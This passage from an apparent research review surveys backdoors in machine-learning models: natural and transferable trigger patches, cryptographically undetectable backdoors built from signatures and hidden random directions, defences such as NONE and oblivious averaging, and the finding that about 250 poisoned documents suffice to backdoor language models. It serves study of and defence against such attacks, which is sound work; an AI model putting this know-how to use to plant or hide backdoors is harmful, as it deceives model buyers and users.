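| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

The patch from model 0 worked slightly better on model 2 than on the model it came from, and the worst result was still 80.9%. But the training sets were hardly independent. Each model trained on a random 80% of the images, or 40,000, and shared about 32,000 of them with each of the other models. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples can carry over between networks trained on separate data, which makes it less likely that the overlap explains everything.

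Next, the team took eight published CIFAR-10 models of different designs. They searched for triggers that worked on three of them at once, to avoid exploiting the quirks of a single model, and tested the triggers on the other five. Most worked more than 70% of the time. The weakest was a change of style meant to make the models classify every image as a cat, which succeeded on about half the images for three of the models.

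When the researchers searched for triggers using only models from one architecture family, such as the ResNets, the triggers usually worked better within that family than outside it. One exception was a patch that made models classify dogs as cats, which worked on nearly all the models. Dogs and cats look alike, so this pair is probably the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

The same pair gave a clearer result with a vision transformer, a design that splits an image into small tiles and learns how they relate to one another. A patch found on the transformer worked 80.4% of the time on that model and 72.4% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Patches found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's patches contained visible features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. A patch with cat-like features can work on any model that has learned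 what cats look like, but the random-looking patches apparently depended on something only the convolutional network had learned.

The team also retrained one network from scratch with different settings and tried the old triggers on it. Smaller batches (fewer images per training step) lowered the success rates by around 20%, though they mostly stayed at about half or more. Changing the length of training or the size of the steps had little effect. As with the hardened models, a new search might find triggers that work better.

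Tao and colleagues conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause. Their results fit this, but they do not report the most direct test, which would be to remove a suspected pattern from the training images, or add more varied images, and check whether the trigger disappeared. When a trigger transfers between models trained on nearly the same images, that doesn't show how much is due to the data and how much to what image classifiers have in common.

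In three rounds of TrojAI, the clean models that most detectors misjudged came disproportionately from one or two of the available datasets. Reese and colleagues suggest that those datasets may produce models with natural weaknesses, or may differ too much from the other datasets for the detectors to work well on them.

### Satellite photographs

The final part of TrojAI's work on natural vulnerabilities measured the effect of circumstances such as the weather or the time of day. Reese and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a classifier that labels buildings in satellite photographs. Schools often have a soccer field, and military bases rarely do, so the classifier may come to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it, without tampering with the classifier.

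To measure such effects, let Y be the true class of an image and let M be 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let Z be some circumstance that does not change the class, such as the hour of the photograph. The average causal effect of changing Z from z′ to z, for images of class y, is

E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y].

The "do" means somebody sets Z to that value, rather than finding images that happen to have it. Reese and colleagues assume that the circumstances are independent of the class and of one another. Under that assumption, the effect is the difference between two error rates that can be measured on a test set.

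A difference between error rates can arise by chance when there are few images, so they turn it into a z-score:

(p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)].

Here p is the error rate among the n images with Z = z, p′ is the rate among the n′ images with Z = z′, and p* is the rate for both groups together. In an invented example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 military sites wrong when the photograph was taken between 8:00 and 9:00, and 1,600 of 4,000 wrong at other times. Then p is 0.2, p′ is 0.4 and p* is 0.36. The denominator is about 0.017 and the z-score is −11.8, far beyond what chance would plausibly produce. With a tenth as many images and the same error rates, the score would be only −3.7.

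The researchers applied this to a vision transformer trained further on Functional Map of the World, which contains more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. The model sorted images into about 60 kinds of site and was right 67% of the time. For each kind of site, the researchers tried many ways of splitting the images by hour, month, cloud cover or location. For military facilities, the most extreme score by hour was −14.3, for photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00. The most extreme by location was −15.5, for a band of five of the 60 zones into which mapmakers divide the globe. The negative scores mean that the model made fewer errors inside that hour or band than outside it.

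These scores are unlikely to be due to chance. The search by hour covered 288 possible windows, and the most extreme of 288 scores produced by chance would rarely go beyond 4 in either direction. But the score grows with the number of images, as the invented example shows, so −14.3 doesn't measure how much the error rate changed. The findings for hour and place may also reflect the same set of photographs, because hour and place may not be independent. The five zones run from 30 to 60 degrees east, and if the recorded hours are in universal time, 8:00 to 9:00 is late morning there, when many imaging satellites pass over.

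The study also didn't separate errors in favour of a label the attacker had chosen from other errors. The hour is a poor trigger for an attacker, because an army can't move a base to another longitude or decide when a satellite will pass. The soccer field would be a much better one, but it was only an illustration. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and suggest that later work check whether the models with high scores are also the ones that detectors wrongly flag as backdoored.

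### A trigger as a flat region

Spurious features explain why a model might respond to a pattern, but not how one pattern can override everything else in an image. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation that covers both planted and unplanted patches.

An image with only three pixels can be treated as a point (x, y, z) in space. A trigger that always sets the third pixel to the value c moves every such point to (x, y, c), which lies on the plane z = c. If the trigger always works, the model gives the target label everywhere on that plane. Conversely, if the model gives a single label everywhere on such a plane, an attacker can trigger that label by setting the third pixel to c.

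Real images work the same way in more dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a patch of three by three pixels fixes 27 of them. The triggered images fill a flat region in which those 27 numbers are constant and the other 3,045 can vary. The paper calls this region a hyperplane, although strictly it is one only when the trigger fixes a single number. The paper also proves that a model has exactly one such region if the trigger works every time and no other trigger exists. This theorem is close to a restatement of what a patch does, and its second condition rarely holds, since Sun and colleagues found many other patterns that set off planted backdoors.

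The explanation of how a network comes to have such a region involves the function applied to each neuron's value. In most networks, the graph of this function bends, which lets the network draw curved boundaries between classes. The most common one, ReLU, outputs 0 for a negative value and leaves a positive one unchanged, so a neuron whose value is positive on almost every input behaves like a plain weighted sum. Wang, Zhai and colleagues trained a network in which they knew which neurons carried the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the values of those neurons were nearly all positive. They did not see this without the trigger, or in a clean network.

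They used this to design a training method called NONE, which repeats four steps:

- Train the network as usual and record every neuron's value on every training image.
- Mark the neurons whose value is positive at least 95% of the time.
- For each marked neuron, discard the training images on which its value is far from its normal range.
- Give the marked neurons new starting weights and continue training.

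In tests on planted backdoors, NONE cut the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%, while the best of four other methods cut it to 30.32%. But NONE failed on large triggers. A 20-by-20-pixel square, which covers about 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, still worked 99.82% of the time.

It did much less against unplanted triggers. The table gives averages over triggers covering between 2% and 12% of the image.

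| Training data | Network | Success after ordinary training | Success after NONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 87.6% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| TrojAI | VGG11 | 72.1% | 56.7% |
| TrojAI | ResNet18 | 54.3% | 35.0% |

On average, these triggers worked 1.75 times less often than before, while the planted ones worked almost 50 times less often. This suggests that too much linearity is not the whole cause of both, since the same treatment should then have helped about equally. A likely reason for the difference is that a poisoned dataset contains a distinct set of images to remove, and NONE found almost all of them. In a clean dataset, the pattern behind the trigger may be spread over thousands of ordinary images that the model needs in order to learn the class.

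### Why data alone can't reveal an attacker

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender looking for poisoned images in a training set can't tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

Suppose a training set has many pictures of cats in hats and few of other animals in hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or people may just like to photograph their cats that way. In both cases, a model trained on the pictures learns to associate hats with cats, and anyone can then use a hat as a trigger. A detector that uses only the pictures and labels can't distinguish the two cases, so it will either flag the innocent pictures or miss the attack unless it is given more information, such as how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs.

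Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left every label correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger without any change to the training set. Earlier researchers had found that antlers likewise act as a trigger for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

The argument applies to a defender who has only the dataset. Someone who kept the original photographs could compare them with the current ones. Khaddaj and colleagues have no reply to this, but few people who download a dataset have the originals. A hat added by computer may also look pasted on, though Khaddaj and colleagues reply that more careful editing would hide the change.

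They also show that existing defences each rely on an assumption and fail when an attacker violates it. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, but a hat used as a trigger can be large. Activation Clustering assumes that poisoned images form a separate group inside the model, but attackers who know this can train the model so that the images don't form one.

Their case rests on examples, not on a proof that covers every detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues later proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that no detector can work against every possible attacker without knowing anything about the attacker, except when the data can take only very few different values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as it often has. The theorem applies to detectors in general, whereas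 the cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors concern particular backdoors built to be hidden.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) shows that a backdoor is harder to defend against when its false labels resemble honest mistakes. The attacker plants the backdoor by changing only labels, and the defender ranks the training images by how suspicious their labels look. When the backdoor turned trucks into deer, the ranking scored 0.976 out of a possible 1, and the trigger worked only 0.2% of the time after the defence. When it turned dogs into cats, the ranking scored 0.727 and the trigger still worked 24.3% of the time. A dog labelled "cat" could be an ordinary slip, which is much less plausible for a truck labelled "deer".

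### Looking for the strongest feature

Since every defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example helps. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on images that have the feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. The strength is

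s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A few pictures of a rare dog breed greatly improve a model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with grass in it changes very little. A planted trigger should be strong because it has no effect on the model's output without poisoned images and controls the output when there are enough of them, so its effect must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues formally assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than every other feature found in the same number of images. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and they see no reason why a defence should then single out the planted one.

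The defense has to find a strong feature without knowing what it looks like. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10, and recorded how each network did on each image. From these records they estimated how much training on any one image helps the network with any other. Poisoned images help one another a lot, because training on one helps the network learn the trigger that the others carry. The program therefore searches for groups of images that help one another a lot, using a fast approximate method because an exact search would take far too long. It scores each image by how often it appears in these groups, removes the top 10%, and trains a new model on the rest.

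The team tested eight planted backdoors, four with correct labels and four with false ones. Before the defence, accuracy on triggered images was as low as 10.67%. Afterwards, it was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight experiments, though clean accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 points. A rival method, ISPL, did slightly better on six of the backdoors, but on one of the other two its accuracy on triggered images was only 71.27%.

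In one experiment the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so even a random half of the dataset contained over a thousand poisoned images. The networks had already learned the trigger fully from these, so one more example made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the dataset solved the problem. But the researchers noticed the problem by examining the poisoned images, which a defender could not do without knowing which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several sample sizes and decide which result to trust.

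All eight experiments used poisoned data. The method removes the highest-scoring images, however low their scores, so it would still discard a tenth of a clean dataset, perhaps including the images with tennis balls. It can make a model safer to use, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data.

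## A backdoor that provably cannot be detected

The advantage of attacking a model without tampering with it depends partly on how well tampering can be hidden. TrojAI's detectors found many planted backdoors, but most came from ordinary data poisoning, which leaves traces in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to build backdoors and proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find them.

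"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and later sells applicants a small change to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. Before using the classifier, the bank can measure its accuracy, try to fool it and perhaps read all of its weights.

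### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training algorithm, Train, with the attacker's algorithm, Backdoor. Train returns a model h, while Backdoor returns a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The models output only −1 or 1, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

A tester receives a model from one of the two algorithms and runs a program A on it, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The program's advantage is

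|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|.

Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a program that is always right has an advantage of 1. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the secret key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive integer k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

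Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, but it squares the number of possible keys. A longer key therefore adds little work for the attacker, while a tester who tries every key soon runs out of time. The definition allows the two kinds of model to differ, as long as nobody can find the difference in a feasible amount of time. Encryption is secure in the same sense. On TrojAI's scale, every efficient detector would have an AUC of practically 0.5.

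Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable to black-box testers, who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers, and to white-box testers, who can also read all the weights.

### A signature as the trigger

The black-box backdoor works with any model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple version that checks the input for a secret code. This version turns each input value into a bit (0 if the value is negative, 1 otherwise) and divides the bits into groups.

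In an invented example, a loan application contains 12 such bits in four groups of three. The parity of a group is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's secret is the pattern 1011, and the model checks whether the four parities match it. An application with the bits 011 100 110 001 has the parities 0101, so the model evaluates it normally. Flipping one bit in each of the first three groups gives 111 000 111 001, which has the parities 1011. The model then gives the answer specified by a thirteenth bit, regardless of the applicant's finances.

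One random application in 16 would match this pattern by accident. With 128 groups, the chance is one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸, and the attacker still has to flip at most 129 bits. A tester who can only submit applications has practically no chance of finding one that the backdoor affects. But anyone who reads the model's code can see the secret pattern. Someone who knows the grouping can also work it out from a single triggered application.

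A digital signature fixes the leak. The signer creates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and uses the signing key to compute a signature σ for any message m. Anyone can use the verification key to check that σ belongs to m, but without the signing key they can't efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

A toy version of the RSA signature method shows how checking can be easier than signing. A checker cubes the signature, divides by 33 and sees whether the remainder equals the message. For the message 4, the signature 16 passes, because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. The signer found 16 by raising 4 to a secret power, 7, and taking the remainder. With numbers this small, a forger could try all 33 possible remainders. Real RSA signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, which leaves too many to try.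 The signer also scrambles the message first, so that a forger can't pick a signature and work out a message to fit it.

The backdoored model treats its input as three parts (w, y, σ). Most of the input is w, a single bit is y, and σ takes up n bits. Its answer is

- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature for the message (w, y)
- h(w, y, σ), the original model's answer, otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y to the desired answer, signs the pair and writes the signature into the last n bits.

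The two models can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and no efficient method can do that if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of cryptography already assumes. The backdoored model must also be practically as accurate as the original, since ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature.

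This backdoor is also harder for outsiders to trigger than the ones in earlier experiments. Sun and colleagues could make their own triggers for backdoored image classifiers, and the patch searches in TrojAI's Round 11 rediscovered planted triggers. Here each application needs its own signature, so seeing other people's triggered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. Trigger inversion could still find weaknesses of the original model, but finding the planted backdoor would require forging a signature.

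A white-box tester can look for the signature checker in the network itself, without having to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one lattice-based checker fits into four layers, some using sine functions. They suggest that it would look fairly natural inside a large network, but don't prove that an inspector would miss it. A defender could refuse any model with such a component, as they could with Bober-Irizar and colleagues' architectural backdoor.

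If the owner doesn't notice the checker, further training will usually leave it intact. The checker finds no valid signature on any input the owner can produce, and small changes to its weights don't alter that, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network from training by running three copies of it and taking the majority answer. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and the gradient is zero everywhere. However, an owner who tried to train this network further would notice that nothing changed, so this method would hide the tampering poorly.

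*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classification and argues that model owners could also use it for protection.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

The white-box backdoor survives a full reading of the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. The main example is a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. For each hidden neuron i, the trainer draws a list of d random numbers g_i from a bell curve, one for each input value, and a random shift b_i between 0 and 1. The neuron computes

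φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g_i and x and adding the results. The trainer never changes these random numbers. Training only finds a weight w_i for each neuron, and the model's answer is the sign of the sum of all the w_i φ_i(x).

The attacker follows this procedure exactly, using the data the client specified, except when drawing the numbers g_i. The attacker first picks a secret list s and then draws each g_i so that ⟨g_i, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5 or −0.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. Writing ⟨g_i, s⟩ as k + ½, the neuron now computes

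cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + (2k + 1)π) = −φ_i(x),

because shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i is 0.1, the neuron's value is about 0.81. Adding s with ⟨g_i, s⟩ = 2.5 raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the value becomes −0.81. The same happens in every neuron, so the whole sum changes sign, whatever weights the training found. The half is only approximate, so the proof also assumes that the original sum is never extremely close to zero.

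The attacker's lists lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s, so researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes". They look like ordinary random numbers in all other directions. Anyone who knows s can see the layers at once, but finding s among thousands of dimensions is apparently very hard.

The precise assumption concerns a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of ordinary random numbers. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, or it is the fractional part of

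γ⟨y, s⟩ + e,

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor and e is a little random noise. The solver has to say which. Keeping only pairs with z close to one half gives the kind of lists the attacker needs. In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that an efficient solver would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on similar problems. Nobody has proved it.

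The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts by supposing that an efficient program could tell backdoored models from honest ones. Someone with a batch of lists of unknown origin could then use them as the hidden layer, run the normal training and give the resulting model to the program. The program's output would show whether the lists were honest or had a hidden direction. If telling those two kinds of list apart is hard, no such program exists.

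For these networks, attacking a clean model is no stealthier than planting a backdoor, because no efficient inspection can find the backdoor. This is a counterexample to the claim that attacks on clean models are always harder to detect. But the backdoor has two serious weaknesses.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker modifies it can subtract one from the other to get s, which triggers the backdoor on every input. But an attacker doesn't need s. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. The same method must also work on clean networks of this kind, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. So the backdoor, though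 undetectable, adds little to what an attacker could already do.

Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the backdoor to add more. They compared the size of their change, which can be as small as d^ε for any fixed ε above 0, with the roughly √d they considered necessary for naturally occurring adversarial examples. But the theorems behind the √d figure show that a change of about that size is usually enough to reach another class, without ruling out a smaller one.

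A weaker result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Again the hidden weights are random and fixed, and the model answers "yes" if the average of its neurons exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves few of the inputs. Adding enough of that direction to an input makes the neurons' values vary more, and because ReLU sets negative values to zero, the average rises above the threshold. This backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse. Its concealment depends on the planted clique conjecture, under which no efficient program can reliably detect a small enough group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction "preliminary" in the conference version of the paper.

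The backdoor again seems to add little. In a clean network of this kind, the average rises in proportion to the overall size of the input, so scaling up every input value would also push the average past the threshold. The secret direction only makes a change of a given size somewhat more effective.

### What this means for certifying robustness

A buyer who accepts that backdoors are undetectable might instead ask for a certificate that the model has no adversarial examples. Such a certificate would rule out both planted and unplanted triggers, at least those that change the input only slightly.

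Suppose a training algorithm produces robust classifiers, and an attacker can backdoor it undetectably. No efficient test can distinguish the attacker's classifier from an honestly trained one, yet every input has a nearby version that it misclassifies, and the key holder can compute that version. An efficient certifier that accepts every robust classifier and rejects every other one would accept the honest classifier and reject the attacker's, which contradicts undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no such certifier can exist, however good future training methods become.

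The argument doesn't rule out certifiers that make mistakes in only one direction, such as one that rejects every model it can't prove robust, including some that are robust. It also doesn't rule out methods such as Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser, which give guarantees only for individual inputs.

The conclusion also requires a robust training algorithm. If the certifier can only query the model, combining any such algorithm with the signature backdoor would complete the argument. If the certifier can read the weights, random Fourier features are a poor example, because the attack that Christ and Gunn noticed means that even the honestly trained networks aren't robust. The logic is sound, but this construction doesn't provide both a robust network and a backdoored one that is indistinguishable from it.

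### What the theorems leave out

The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed. Most neural networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. An attacker could plant the same structure in a deep network's starting weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it would survive training. The proofs also do not cover backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets. They suspect that existing defences would usually detect such backdoors.

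The white-box attack also depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers. The buyer could supply them, require a proof that the trainer drew them honestly, or have several independent servers generate them together. Proving that the whole training run was honest would take the trainer much more work than the training itself. Such a proof would also help only a buyer who knows which algorithm to ask for, not one who hires the company for its expertise.

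The theorems describe what happens as n grows, but they don't give the network size at which the backdoor becomes safe from a real inspector. If the attacker wants to change only 100 of 10,000 input values, the security comes from a hidden direction in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. A less visible trigger is therefore easier to find in the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether building this backdoor takes special cryptographic software or only ordinary numerical libraries.

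*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the white-box result to larger networks. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two of them behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. This can hide a signature checker even from someone who reads the code. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far too slow to be practical and that the honest models must contain obfuscated programs too. A buyer who normally receives readable weights would notice the obfuscation and could refuse the model.

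Bogdanov and colleagues developed an alternative for deep networks in which the version without the backdoor is more natural. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A, which turns n whole numbers into m values, where m is smaller than n. The later layers can learn freely, as long as they never stretch or shrink differences too much. To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a random list z of 1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z give almost the same output.

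This trigger makes two different inputs look the same to the network, instead of making a small change look large. An attacker might use it to create a false match in a system that compares images. Unlike the 2022 guarantee against detection, this one holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, whose advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is small when the first layer compresses the input heavily. But an efficient tester can achieve roughly that advantage, whereas the 2022 white-box constructions leave efficient testers only a negligible one, if their hardness assumptions hold.

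Matrices of this kind without a backdoor also send some lists z almost to zero, but under standard assumptions nobody can find one efficiently. An attacker who plants the backdoor knows such a list. With random Fourier features, by contrast, an outsider could do better than the key holder. In tests with 100 inputs and 20 outputs, the planted list gave a result of size 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got down to only 0.09.

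These experiments are only a first check. Bogdanov and colleagues say that a backdoor this strong may no longer be statistically undetectable, although efficient tests might still fail to detect it. They also trained a network with 784 inputs and a first layer of 256 values to compare pictures of clothing. Its √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size. The network produces lists of features instead of labels, because a final layer with only ten outputs would break the rule about shrinking differences.

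Bogdanov and colleagues describe two other constructions from 2026 that target ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues hide a backdoor in classifiers that are already trained, using an assumption similar to the one for ReLU networks. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues plant one in a classifier's internal features and report that it withstood several defences.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

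*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

The 2022 paper had already proposed a simple version for models that output a number between −1 and 1. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. The average can't change sharply between nearby inputs, so a small trigger has little effect. If the correct answer also changes gradually between nearby inputs, averaging adds only limited error. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

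An attacker can also defeat the averaging by making the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. This hardly changes overall accuracy, because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model at random points far from the input and work out the answer from its outputs there.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong result for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 90, the program should return 17 and 68, which add up to 85. Each calculation depends on the random u, so it doesn't matter whether the program would add x and y correctly if given them directly. All three steps are correct more than half the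 time, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The researchers proved similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and for yes-or-no tasks that depend mainly on a few simple patterns, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. The defender never reads the model's weights and makes assumptions only about the task, not about whoever trained the model.

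That is also the main limitation, because whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has shown how to determine this from the labels of unrelated photographs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for practical models. The defence also has to require fewer resources than training a new model, or the buyer could train one instead.

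### When a defender can recognise a trigger

The undetectability theorems concern a tester who has the model but no triggered input. A defender who watches the model in use is better off, because the attacker eventually has to submit a triggered input. For example, a defender who had found the signature checker could run it on each loan application and reject any with a valid signature.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game:

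- The attacker chooses an honest function f from a known class F, and a distribution of inputs.
- Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
- The attacker chooses a second function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise defence could be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns 1 on it and an f* that returns 1 on some other input. Either function, paired with its input, would then look like an ordinary function with a random input. In practice attackers choose their triggers, as Gu and colleagues chose a yellow square, so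 the game is easier for the defender than many actual attacks.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend on the VC dimension of F, which measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC(F)·ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, and never less than one half. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand, up to that constant factor. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

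To win, the defender uses the model to label a small batch of random inputs, learns a rule from them and uses that rule to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many batches and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's output. This works because the backdoor affects so few inputs that most batches contain none of them.

Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, and since neural networks can represent such circuits, none works for all neural networks either.

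An attacker who can only poison the labels of training data can't make full use of this kind of backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. The 2022 attacks avoid this limit because the attacker changes the network directly or controls its random numbers.

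Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

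The defender in this experiment received thousands of correctly labelled triggers, which a real defender would rarely have. Kaneko therefore also tried getting examples from the backdoored model with PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method for text. The backdoor activated only when the input contained all of its secret strings. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So the attacker can still make triggers hard to find, even though poisoning can't make the rule impossible to learn.

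## How backdoored language models differ from clean ones

A rule based on a fixed trigger phrase is about the easiest for a language model to learn, and planting one takes far fewer than the 10,000 examples in Kaneko's experiment. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. If the attack needed a fixed percentage, it would be harder against larger models, which train on more text.

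### 250 documents

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

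A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write normally until it met the trigger, and then to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

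With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model by the end of training, but no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest one, yet the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the documents' smaller share of the training data.

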